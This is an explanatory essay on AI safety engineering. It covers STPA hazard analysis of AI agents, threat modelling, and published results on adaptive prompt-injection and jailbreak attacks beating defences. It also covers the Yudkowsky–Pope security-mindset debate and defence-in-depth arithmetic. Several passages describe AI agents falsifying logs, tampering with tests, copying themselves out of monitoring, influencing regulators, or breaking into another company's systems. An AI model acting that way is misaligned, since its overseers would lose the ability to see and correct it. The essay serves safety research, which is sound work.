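Some of the first demonstrations concerned narrow systems. Mylius (2025) credits Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's *From Silos to Systems* (2024) with case studies that connected unsafe control actions in such systems to loss scenarios, STPA's term for the causes found in its last step. Mylius's own paper, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to see whether it would find causes of harm that a less structured approach might miss.

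Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent for research on confidential code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work. Mylius listed 18 hazards and concentrated on one, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He drew the control structure, applied the four questions to every command, and worked out causes for four of the unsafe control actions he found.

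One cause was organisational. The safeguards team detects an attempt to send data out but delays shutting the agent down, because research managers want the work finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. Another was technical. A bug prevents the agent's memory from resetting, and nobody finds out because the design includes no check that a reset has worked. A third was the assumption that the human auditor would always judge the agent's work impartially. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the security staff's lack of authority, because that is a fact about the company.

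The comparison with the original safety case is less informative than it looks. That safety case was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is unsurprising that further work on it found more. Mylius also did not have a second team spend the same time on the problem with another method, and he says that other systematic approaches might produce similar results.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) catalogues causes of loss of control for analysts to draw on. "Loss of control" is a common name for the worry that people will be unable to direct or stop an AI system. Under STAMP, every accident is a loss of control, so the same vocabulary covers a faulty valve and an AI that no longer accepts commands.

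The catalogue covers a single loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI. Barrett and colleagues went through the loop's components and asked how an AI could make each one inadequate. Under the control algorithm, they list a company that depends on its AI so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off, and a regulator that relaxes a rule after a quiet period that was only luck. Under the process model, they list people who underestimate what the AI can do and others who overestimate it and trust it with work beyond its ability. They even include an AI that disregards a command because obeying would put the system in a hazardous state. Disobeying would be safer in that case, as with the pilots who refuse an instruction.

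They tried out the catalogue on an imagined case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor chat conversations for bomb threats. They found the framework straightforward to apply and many of its entries relevant. This is mild support, because they also invented the case. They don't claim that the framework is the best possible one, and they excluded systems with several interacting agents and systems in which an AI is the controller. A company whose agents review each other's code would therefore need a larger catalogue.

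The study by Carlucci and colleagues most resembles the database example. They studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from AI developers' public documents, regulation and research. In their control structure, an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent all control the same process, the company's code. One of the eight hazards they list is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do.

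One unsafe control action they found is that the oversight team orders the agent to stop only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger but taken too long to get a decision through the company's procedures, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. Either delay can happen without any part of the system failing. Such delays are realistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session ends. By then the agent's changes may already be part of the company's code.

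They also used two related methods, which revealed problems that STPA did not. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which looks for gaps in early descriptions of a system, produced about 50 items from the developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant law. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such a person may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't check.

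The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, deals with the ordinary variation in how people work. For example, exceptions to the rules accumulate, somebody removes an alert that has never caught anything, and the same reviewers receive more of the agent's code each month. Each adjustment is reasonable but weakens the safeguards. STPA can miss this drift because analysts usually apply it to a diagram of how control should work, which stays the same as the work changes.

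By 2026 researchers were also using language models to run STPA. The method suits them in one respect, because much of the work is filling in large tables. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so a thorough table doesn't depend on the model listing every case itself.

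They then ran STPA on the class of tools theirs belongs to. The hazards included an analysis with no record of which model wrote it and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors. From these hazards they derived 29 rules, 21 for how the tool writes an analysis and 8 for the record-keeping and checks around it. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all 8 of the others. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the writing rules and 3 of the others.

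These scores partly reflect vocabulary, because a program counted a rule as recovered if the text matched certain word patterns. In a separate test on 20 adversarial prompts, the writing rules raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. This suggests that the rules make the tool more careful, for example about citing standards that don't exist, but gives little evidence about whether it identifies the right hazards. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump in how many rules the tool recovered disappeared when they repeated the run under fixed settings, which is a reason to be cautious about one-off results from language models.

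### How far to trust an analysis

A company that runs a coding agent on its own database can map and change its own control structure, so it largely meets the condition for transfer. The developer of a general-purpose model meets it less well, because it may not know how customers use the model. Outsiders have to rely on published documents. Carlucci and colleagues found more useful material in these than they had expected, but could not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice.

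The AI itself is harder to fit into the method. To explain an unsafe command, analysts examine the controller's process model, which is its picture of the system it controls. They can read an automatic brake's process model in its code and ask an engineer what she believed, but nobody can reliably read a trained AI's process model. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, therefore treats the steps as needing reinterpretation for trained controllers. Analysts can still ask what would happen if the agent's picture of the database were wrong, without knowing how it came to be wrong. They also have to remember that an agent can influence the people above it on the drawing, as Mylius's auditor illustrates.

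The results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which make such judgements visible enough for others to challenge. Leveson and Thomas are less concerned, at least about mistakes over who controls whom. If an analyst mistakenly draws a command as feedback, they will find the same scenario in a later step, which covers missing and delayed feedback.

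That defence works only for things included in the control structure diagram. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is logically plausible because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But this completeness applies only to the commands that the analysts have listed. If they had left out the billing team, the four questions would not have led them to the overnight deletion. Tetteh and colleagues' tool has the same limit, because the language model draws the control structure before the tool creates the blank entries. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee finding every hazard.

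A thorough analysis also makes it hard to decide what to fix first. Mylius numbers at least 24 commands, so asking the four questions about each gives at least 96 entries to consider, and each entry can have several causes. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking entries by the losses they lead to. This distinguishes a leak of customer data from a slow website, but not a likely leak from an unlikely one. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank their findings. They argue that estimating likelihood would require operational data that developers don't publish, and that estimates based on public documents would seem more precise than they are.

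They are right that an invented number is worse than none. In 2013 two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had calculated one such event in 10 million flight hours. But a company with 96 entries and three engineers still has to choose among them, and it will estimate likelihoods to do so, whether or not it writes them down. A developer with records of past incidents and near misses could at least base its choice on those.

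Finding hazards does not by itself show that STPA prevents accidents, and much of the favourable evidence comes from people close to the method. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more. Some comparisons involved a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Such tests are the most persuasive kind because the analysts can't use hindsight, but for details Leveson and Thomas refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STAMP workshops.

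The sources also disagree about cost. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, says the systems approach allows methods "orders of magnitude less expensive" than the traditional ones. Tetteh and colleagues, who are sympathetic to STPA, call it tedious and regard its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Both may be right if the older methods are even more laborious. But an AI company that currently relies on workshops and internal discussions would be comparing STPA with something much cheaper than a full fault tree.

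Mylius cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is an impressive result for so little work, but the judgement was made in hindsight. Google's account also has two authors, one of whom, John Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook.

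None of the AI studies measured accidents. Mylius, Barrett and colleagues, and Carlucci and colleagues analysed systems they had taken from a paper, imagined or pieced together, and Tetteh and colleagues measured the output of a tool. Mylius proposes that an AI company have one or two people analyse a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, and compare the hazards they find with those the company already knew about, while tracking the cost. If the company also kept the list of hazards and checked later incidents against it, it would learn which incidents the analysts had foreseen using STPA.

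## Planning for an intelligent opponent

The company with the coding agent lost 30,000 paying customers' records because two teams happened to change the same accounts on the same night. A saboteur who knew both schedules could cause the same loss without relying on chance, by marking the accounts inactive after the engineer had approved the deletion. The company could work out from old schedules how often the two jobs overlap by chance, but not how likely sabotage is.

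### Failures that someone looks for

Suppose an AI model behaves unsafely on one input in a million. A user who sends it 100 random inputs meets an unsafe one with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or one in ten thousand. Somebody who sends a million random inputs finds one with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. A directed search needs far fewer tries. If every reply revealed which half of the remaining inputs contained the unsafe one, 20 tries would be enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. No model gives an attacker such clean answers, but an attacker who can tell whether the last attempt came closer than the one before is no longer guessing at random.

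Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a more extreme example in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an imaginary conversation. A program that reads one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Finding one by trying a billion random inputs a second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program may still find one.

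A low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't show that a system will withstand an attack. The rate is more useful for predicting accidents, provided the engineer also considers how many requests the system will handle. If one request in a million is unsafe, a billion requests would include about 1,000 unsafe ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of their test queries was to produce a given bad behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast the risk at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast presumably holds only while later queries resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will look for queries that don't.

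An attacker also makes the usual calculation of risk less reliable. That calculation multiplies how often a bad event happens by the damage it does. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that this treats the two numbers as independent, whereas a more damaging attack may be more attractive to the attacker. Storing valuable paintings in a cellar makes a burglary more likely, but it doesn't make a pipe more likely to burst. The chance of a computer break-in can also change quickly, rising when somebody publishes a flaw and falling when users install the patch, so past incidents are a poor guide to the next month.

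### Writing a threat model

Security engineers prepare for attacks by writing a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. The company could write one for its coding agent in five steps.

Threat modelling begins with the assets, the things worth protecting. These include the customers' records and the password that the agent uses to reach the database, since anyone who has it can change the records without the agent. The next step is to identify the adversaries. A thief may want to sell the records, a customer may want a free subscription, and an employee with a grudge may want to destroy the data.

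The third step is to write down what each adversary can do. The customer can send a support ticket that the agent will read, and the employee knows that large deletions run at 2 a.m. The analysts then trace the paths from those abilities to the assets. For example, the customer writes a ticket that the agent mistakes for an instruction, the agent proposes marking the account as paid, and a busy engineer approves. Finally, the company decides whether to remove, block or monitor each path, or accept the risk. It could remove the path in this example by having a separate agent with no access to the database read the tickets.

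Designers are often bad at finding attack paths in their own systems. In *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"* (Shostack + Associates, 2008), the security consultant Adam Shostack observed that people who know a system well usually like it, and spend their time on reasons why nobody could attack it. He called this "creator-blindness" and doubted that urging designers to think like an attacker would fix it. A company can avoid the problem by having somebody other than the designers trace the paths.

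Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to language models and distinguishes three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker has the whole model and can observe its internal states. At the next, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the scores the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the finished text. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download has to assume the highest level, whatever its other precautions.

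Anyone writing a threat model for AI also has to specify which of three opponents it covers, because a safeguard that stops one can be useless against another.

| Opponent | Example | Position of the user |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider attacking the model | A stranger plants instructions on a web page that an agent will read | Victim |
| A person misusing the model | A user wants help with a weapon | Attacker |
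| The AI system itself | An agent alters the log of its own actions | Victim, and probably unaware |

Nasr and colleagues use "prompt injection" for an outsider's attempt to turn a model against its user's wishes, and "jailbreak" for a user's attempt to get round the developer's limits. An agent that asks the user to confirm every risky action may thwart an outsider, but a user who wants to misuse the agent will just confirm. The developer can close that user's account, but the outsider may not have one.

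An agent that works against its operators differs from both because it may already have a valid password and be able to read the code of the safeguards around it. This possibility became real in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### How published defences fare against adaptive attackers

Most of the measurements concern outsiders and misusers, and they are discouraging. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models. For most of them, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But developers commonly test such defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence.

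For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it, improved the attack in response to the results, and gave it plenty of computing power. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences add emphasis to the user's request so that the model won't lose track of it. A fixed set of attacks beat these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people took part, and the human attackers succeeded on every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded on none.

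Some of the 12 defences may still stop casual attackers, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could beat each defence, not how much money or skill it would take. They also tested each defence on its own and warn that the success rates are not comparable from one defence to another. But their main criticism stands. Even if only 1% of last year's attacks succeed against a product, a buyer can infer very little about how well it would withstand an attacker who has studied it.

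Attackers can also try again, so it matters whether a success rate refers to one attempt or a whole campaign. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a set of training exercises that teach a model whose instructions take priority when they conflict. To test the result, 127 paid attackers tried to break a version of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, refining their attacks as they went. Against the original model, 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but the attackers made about 33 attempts at each task on average and succeeded at 36.2% of the tasks.

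After the training, 0.4% of attempts succeeded. The attackers worked harder, making about 52 attempts per task, but succeeded at only 11.7% of tasks. That fell to 7.1% when the developers added a monitor that checked the model's output. This is progress against people who were adapting, and better evidence than a fixed list could give. The attackers still succeeded at about one task in 14, and they were working for bounties that were usually $510. A criminal group with more to gain could keep trying for longer.

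*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports on a competition between attacking and defending programs, held in March and April 2026. Entrants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, all running on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model. The programs met in 18,422 battles of at most ten rounds each, across 21 scenarios. Eleven of the scenarios involved instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and six involved leaks of private data.

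Before comparing the entries, the organisers ran their own basic attacker against their own basic defender 50 times per scenario. The attacker won more than 70% of the battles in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine. An average over the 21 scenarios would hide this spread, and a real attacker would choose one of the seven scenarios where the defence was weakest. In three scenarios the attacker never won, but 50 losses in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and a better attacker might win more often. Larger models may also give different results.

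### Extending STPA to deliberate attacks

Engineers can reuse some of their safety analysis to find an attacker's paths. Williams, Clark and colleagues (2023) of Sandia National Laboratories describe how analysts who protect nuclear plants from sabotage already turn fault trees from accident studies into models of what a saboteur could do and where. This works because a saboteur could cause the same combinations of failures that release radioactivity in an accident, although the probabilities of random failure don't apply to sabotage.

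Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, did something similar with STPA. Their version, STPA-Sec, differs in the last step, where analysts look for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. A gunner may fire on a friendly aircraft because a sensor broke or because an enemy faked its signal. In both cases, the same false belief leads to the same unsafe command.

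Young and Leveson want defenders to pay less attention to the attacker at first. An engineer has some control over the states a system can enter, but very little over who will attack it or why. Dangerous states are also usually fewer than possible attackers, and a constraint that rules one out can protect against attackers nobody has thought of. In the database example, rechecking the list at 2 a.m. stops the bad deletion whether the billing team or a saboteur changed the accounts.

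Leveson (2020) later argued, in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, for merging safety and security into one subject. She says that people are free to define the two terms as they like, so they should choose the definitions that best help them prevent losses. She proposes a definition that covers both, which means that security has to include more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

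Analysts who use this approach still need a threat model. Suppose the saboteur can edit the list of approved records as well as the accounts. The check at 2 a.m. would then compare one falsified list with another and let the deletion go ahead. The analysts would notice this only if they knew which files the saboteur could access, and a control structure does not include that information. They can use the control structure to identify what they have to protect, but they need the threat model to judge whether a proposed protection would survive an attack.

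### When safety and security need opposite designs

A merged analysis will also reveal conflicts between the two goals. If the power fails, an electrically locked office door should unlock so that people can escape a fire. But a thief can then get in by cutting the power. The usual compromise is a door that always opens from the inside and stays locked from the outside. This works because the people escaping and the thief are on different sides of the door, but not every conflict can be resolved so easily.

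Menon and Vidalis catalogue such conflicts, which can arise at any stage, from setting a system's first requirements to responding to an incident.

| Decision | Safety engineer's preference | Security engineer's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an update | Test the changed system again before using it | Install it before attackers exploit the flaw |
| Dealing with a compromised machine | Keep it running until the wider system is in a safe state | Isolate it or switch it off |
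| Buying several different backups | Buy them, so that one fault can't disable all of them | Limit them, because every supplier is another way in |
| Talking about an incident | Share the details so that others can learn | Restrict the details while others are still vulnerable |
| Harm in progress | Stop it at once | Sometimes let it continue, to learn about the attacker |

Some of the conflicts between safety and security are technical. A safety engineer wants to know the longest time a calculation can take, because a late command to a brake may be as bad as none, but a security engineer may want to add random delays, because an attacker can work out a secret key by timing the calculations that use it.

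The conflict over updates is especially awkward for AI models. A developer that learns of a new way to make its model ignore its instructions might retrain the model within a few days. A hospital that had spent months testing the old version would then have a model that behaves slightly differently throughout, and no evidence that it still handles drug doses correctly. If the hospital refused the update, it would keep a weakness that attackers know about. With ordinary software, an engineer could read the changed lines and test the functions they affect, but retraining doesn't produce a list of changes to check.

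Menon and Vidalis suggest settling each conflict in favour of one side and adding a layer of protection for the other. While it tests the new version, the hospital could keep the old one and stop the model from reading any document from outside. This is sensible as long as someone checks that the extra layer doesn't create a hazard of its own. For example, doctors who can no longer show the model a referral letter may start retyping the letters and make mistakes.

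Stopping an AI agent raises the same problem as switching off a compromised machine. A security team that suspects an attack will want to stop the agent immediately, but stopping it halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither place. The company could prepare for this by designing the agent's jobs to be safe to interrupt, but it has to do so before the attack.

### An agent that can act on its controllers

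Safety engineers have mostly worked with processes that don't interfere with the people and machines controlling them. A chemical reactor can overheat, but it can't edit the temperature log, persuade the plant manager to ignore an alarm or lobby the safety inspectorate. In the essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's book, Sourbut (2026) argues that AI agents may interfere with their controllers. Sourbut worked on models of this risk at the UK government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

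Sourbut starts from Leveson's control loop. The controllers of an AI agent include the company that runs it, the researchers who develop it, their managers, and above them regulators, courts and the public. As agents become more capable and acquire more general tools, they could in principle interfere with any of these controllers. An agent might do so because somebody told it to or because it has goals of its own. Sourbut concludes that in either case controlling the agent may become a security problem, in which an attacker could exploit anything that weakens a controller.

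Sourbut gives examples for several levels. An agent that falsified its logs or tampered with a test would prevent the company running it from seeing what it does. An agent that copied itself to a computer elsewhere would be outside the company's monitoring altogether. Regulators may have good information and legal powers, but lobbying could change how they understand the problem or what they decide to do, and propaganda could do the same to voters.

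On this view, people would probably lose control of AI through a series of breaches, each making the next easier. An agent might escape its confinement, a company might deploy a model unwisely, or a legislature might miss its chance to pass a law. Regulators are badly placed to interrupt such a sequence because safety standards, as Leveson points out in her book, can take years to write or change.

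Sourbut shows that these routes exist, but not that AI agents will take them. The routes also vary widely in difficulty. An agent with write access to its own log could falsify it today, whereas capturing a regulator would take sustained influence over many people. Companies can use the argument without settling how likely the harder routes are. They can go through the control structure and check what the agent can reach at each level.

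Some of Sourbut's examples do not require a hostile agent. When a company automates its research, fewer people see the work, so fewer can object or report wrongdoing. Decisions then rest with a small group that outsiders can more easily pressure or corrupt. A company that tested its agents only for bad intentions would miss this problem, because it would arise even if the AI did exactly what its managers asked.

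Sourbut also expects AI to strengthen some of the controllers. AI could trace actions back to the agent responsible, warn people when someone is manipulating them, and help slow-moving regulators keep up. Whether this works depends partly on how far people can trust the AI doing the checking, since the agent could try to interfere with it too.

### The dispute over the security mindset

Whether AI developers should plan for their own model as an opponent is part of a longer dispute about the security mindset, the habit of asking how someone or something could make a system fail. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, described the habit in his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*. He and a friend had once opened an ant farm and found a card to fill in so that the company could post them the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested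 that the company would send live ants to any address he gave.

He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, so they tend not to notice how others could make them fail. He suspected that it is easier to teach someone cryptography than to teach them to look for such failures.

The habit includes worrying about failures that look harmless. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* made this point in response to Schneier. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that nobody would receive any replies. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have predicted this by thinking hard about what people might send to the address, but they could also have avoided it without any prediction by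 using only addresses they controlled.

Yudkowsky builds his 2017 dialogue on that difference. He uses "ordinary paranoia" for imagining attacks and blocking each one, and "security mindset" for reducing the number of assumptions that a system's security depends on. An ordinarily paranoid programmer who fears that someone will read the password file might encrypt it and hide the key. But the computer needs the key to check a password, so the key must be somewhere on the machine. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because an attacker who can read the disk can probably read them all.

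A programmer with a security mindset would have the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets nothing that the system would accept as a password. The programmer should still protect the file in case the hash turns out to have a flaw, but the main defence no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

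A summary page on the forum LessWrong, also called *Security Mindset*, states the standard more formally. The system needs a positive argument that it is secure, with few assumptions, each very certain, and a conclusion that guarantees something useful. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky allows that ordinary paranoia may be enough for a simple system whose builders can copy established practice. He thinks builders of something entirely new need more, because they have to invent the practices themselves.

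Yudkowsky applied this to AGI in his reply to a colleague who thought such a system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight. He argued that nobody should have to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set limit, stop until a programmer has checked it. This is good advice even for people who share the colleague's expectations, since the precaution does little harm if they are right. It assumes that the measurement is accurate, which is harder to ensure if the system can influence it.

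Yudkowsky's case for applying the security mindset to AI also depends on the premise that an opponent does not have to be a person. He argues that random testing misses rare failures whenever some process selects for them, and that this process can be a powerful search inside the AI. Alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) makes the most detailed objection to this in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

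Pope argues that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some AI models, or double a model's size, and it will usually still work. Equivalent changes to a rocket or an encryption scheme would be disastrous. Commenters on his essay replied that he misreads the term "security mindset". Schneier's first example of it was about sending ants by post, so it was never a set of facts about how computers behave. The commenters have a point, but Pope's examples do weaken the cruder argument that AI must be fragile because conventional software is.

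Pope's better objection is that training is not an adversary. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the training process will not adapt to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack models after release. By his account, ChatGPT's training held up in most ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever user. He notes that the attack comes from the user, and that ChatGPT does not try to break its own rules.

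The 99% figure is less comforting for a company that trains many models. If each of 100 training runs had an independent 1% chance of producing a model with bad values, the chance of at least one such model would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The company would keep the model that scored best on its tests, so if models with bad values were better at passing those tests, it would tend to select one. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of selection, which can happen without anyone intending it.

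Pope also argues that good values don't require perfect resistance to attack. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person act badly, but we don't conclude that nobody is decent. He thinks it matters more whether a person or an AI tries to avoid situations that would corrupt them. This is a reasonable standard for judging values, but it is less useful to a company that connects an agent to its customers' records, because the company still has to deal with attacks that succeed even when the agent tries to avoid them.

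The two sides agree on more than the essays suggest. Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. In the discussion that followed, he added that the field had already made enormous progress on building AI that doesn't exploit loopholes in what its developers ask for. A commenter replied that training searches for whatever program scores best, and that this program may be trying to trick people even though the training process isn't. On this view, developers need a security mindset when they choose what to reward.

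Another commenter complained that people who predict failures have little to lose, because everyone remembers the warnings that came true and forgets the others. The commenter thought it would be fairer to give credit only for failures that someone has demonstrated. This is a sound rule for judging forecasters, but it is less suitable for deciding when to take precautions, at least where the first demonstration could do great harm.

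The remaining disagreement is mainly an empirical one about how often ordinary training produces a model that works against its developers. Neither Yudkowsky nor Pope measured that. A developer who can't yet tell whether a particular model is trustworthy doesn't need to wait for them to agree, and can plan safeguards in case it isn't, as the company did in the safety case that Mylius studied.

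## Layers of protection and why they fail together

A developer that can't tell whether its model is trustworthy will want more than one safeguard around it. Engineers call this defence in depth, and they arrange the protective layers so that no single failure leads to a loss. It works badly when one cause defeats several layers at once, known as a common-cause failure. The nuclear industry has one of the most detailed versions of defence in depth, including rules for keeping the layers separate.

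### Five levels in a nuclear plant

Nuclear designers began by putting physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public. A water-cooled reactor usually has four: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around it, the sealed circuit that holds the coolant, and the containment building. The barriers also need protection, according to *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Five levels of equipment and procedures provide it.

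| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, regular inspection |
| 3 | Control the accidents the designers planned for | Engineered safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit the consequences | Extra equipment, accident management by staff |
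| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

A nuclear plant has several layers of protection against a broken coolant pipe. Good materials make a break unlikely, and inspectors look for corrosion before it becomes dangerous. If the pipe breaks anyway, safety systems start automatically to keep the core cool. If those fail too, the staff can improvise, for example by pumping in fresh water from any source they can find. If radioactive material still escapes, the authorities tell people to shelter or leave.

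Early plants generally had only the first three levels. The industry added more after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which showed that conditions could exceed what the designers had planned for.

Two of the IAEA's rules forbid relying on some layers to make up for missing or weak ones. A plant may not keep running with one element of its defences missing just because the others still work, and designers may not use accident management to excuse a weak design. A company that applied the first rule to its coding agent would stop the agent whenever the monitoring system went down.

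The levels also have to be independent, so that a failure at one doesn't spread to the next. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and at the same time disable the equipment meant to deal with it, so engineers put duplicate safety systems in separate fire zones. Sometimes independence is impossible. If the reactor's pressure vessel suddenly burst, engineers couldn't rely on any other level, so they compensate with better materials, more inspections and wider safety margins.

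Most severe accidents at nuclear plants develop slowly enough for the staff to work out what is wrong and restart a failed system. People overseeing AI systems may not have that much time, since a coding agent can delete 30,000 accounts before anyone has read the first alert.

### Reason's slices of cheese

The Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of layered protection. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared each layer to a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but a loss happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

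Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as an alarm nobody trusts or an understaffed hospital ward. Latent conditions can go unnoticed for years, but managers can find and fix them before an accident, whereas specific unsafe acts are hard to foresee.

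The Swiss cheese image owes a good deal to nuclear engineering. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to an evening in 1987 when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Another colleague, Rob Lee, later suggested the comparison to cheese.

Several safety researchers think the model is out of date. Leveson calls it a new version of the domino model of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next. She objects to its assumptions that the barriers are independent and that chance partly decides whether the holes line up. Erik Hollnagel objects to the straight arrow through the holes, because causes and effects in a complex system can act on each other. Others complain that investigators can't tell from the drawing what counts as a slice or a hole in a real organisation.

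Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics concentrate on the simplified drawing of 2000 and neglect Reason's earlier versions, which included the decisions of senior managers. They also point out that Leveson misreads the model when she describes an operator's unsafe act as its last event, because the last event is the accident. Their suggestion that some of the criticism had commercial motives is less useful, because Reason and the rival consultants both had methods to sell. Reason co-directed a consultancy with Wreathall.

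Leveson's point about independence matters most for AI. Reason's text partly answers it, because in his account a single latent condition can open holes in several slices. A budget cut, for instance, may leave a plant with tired operators and overdue maintenance. But drawing the slices apart suggests that the holes are unrelated, and people do misread the drawing. In a survey of health professionals that Larouzee and Le Coze describe, only half understood that the arrow led to an accident. The image is a good reminder that a loss usually takes more than one failure, but a designer can't use it to work out how many layers are enough.

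### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

If n layers fail independently, each with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is

P = pⁿ

This formula is attractive because it gives engineers figures that they could never get by testing. American regulators expect the safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and a single test rig would take more than 100,000 years to run for that long. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that engineers can instead measure how often each part fails in a laboratory and calculate the chance that both fail. If two independent parts each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is 0.0001², or one in a hundred million.

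Now suppose that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once. The probability that all the layers fail becomes approximately

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the probability of the shared cause. The second is the probability that all the layers fail independently. In Hendrycks's example of three layers that each stop 90% of attempts, p = 0.1 and n = 3, so independent layers all fail with probability 0.001. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability is 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.011, about eleven times as high.

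| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The fourth layer barely changes the last column, because extra layers shrink only the second term. However many layers there are, the probability can't fall below βp, which is 0.01 here. Keeping three layers and halving β to 0.05 would reduce the probability to about 0.006. So once a system has two or three layers, the designers will usually gain more by looking for what the layers share than by adding another.

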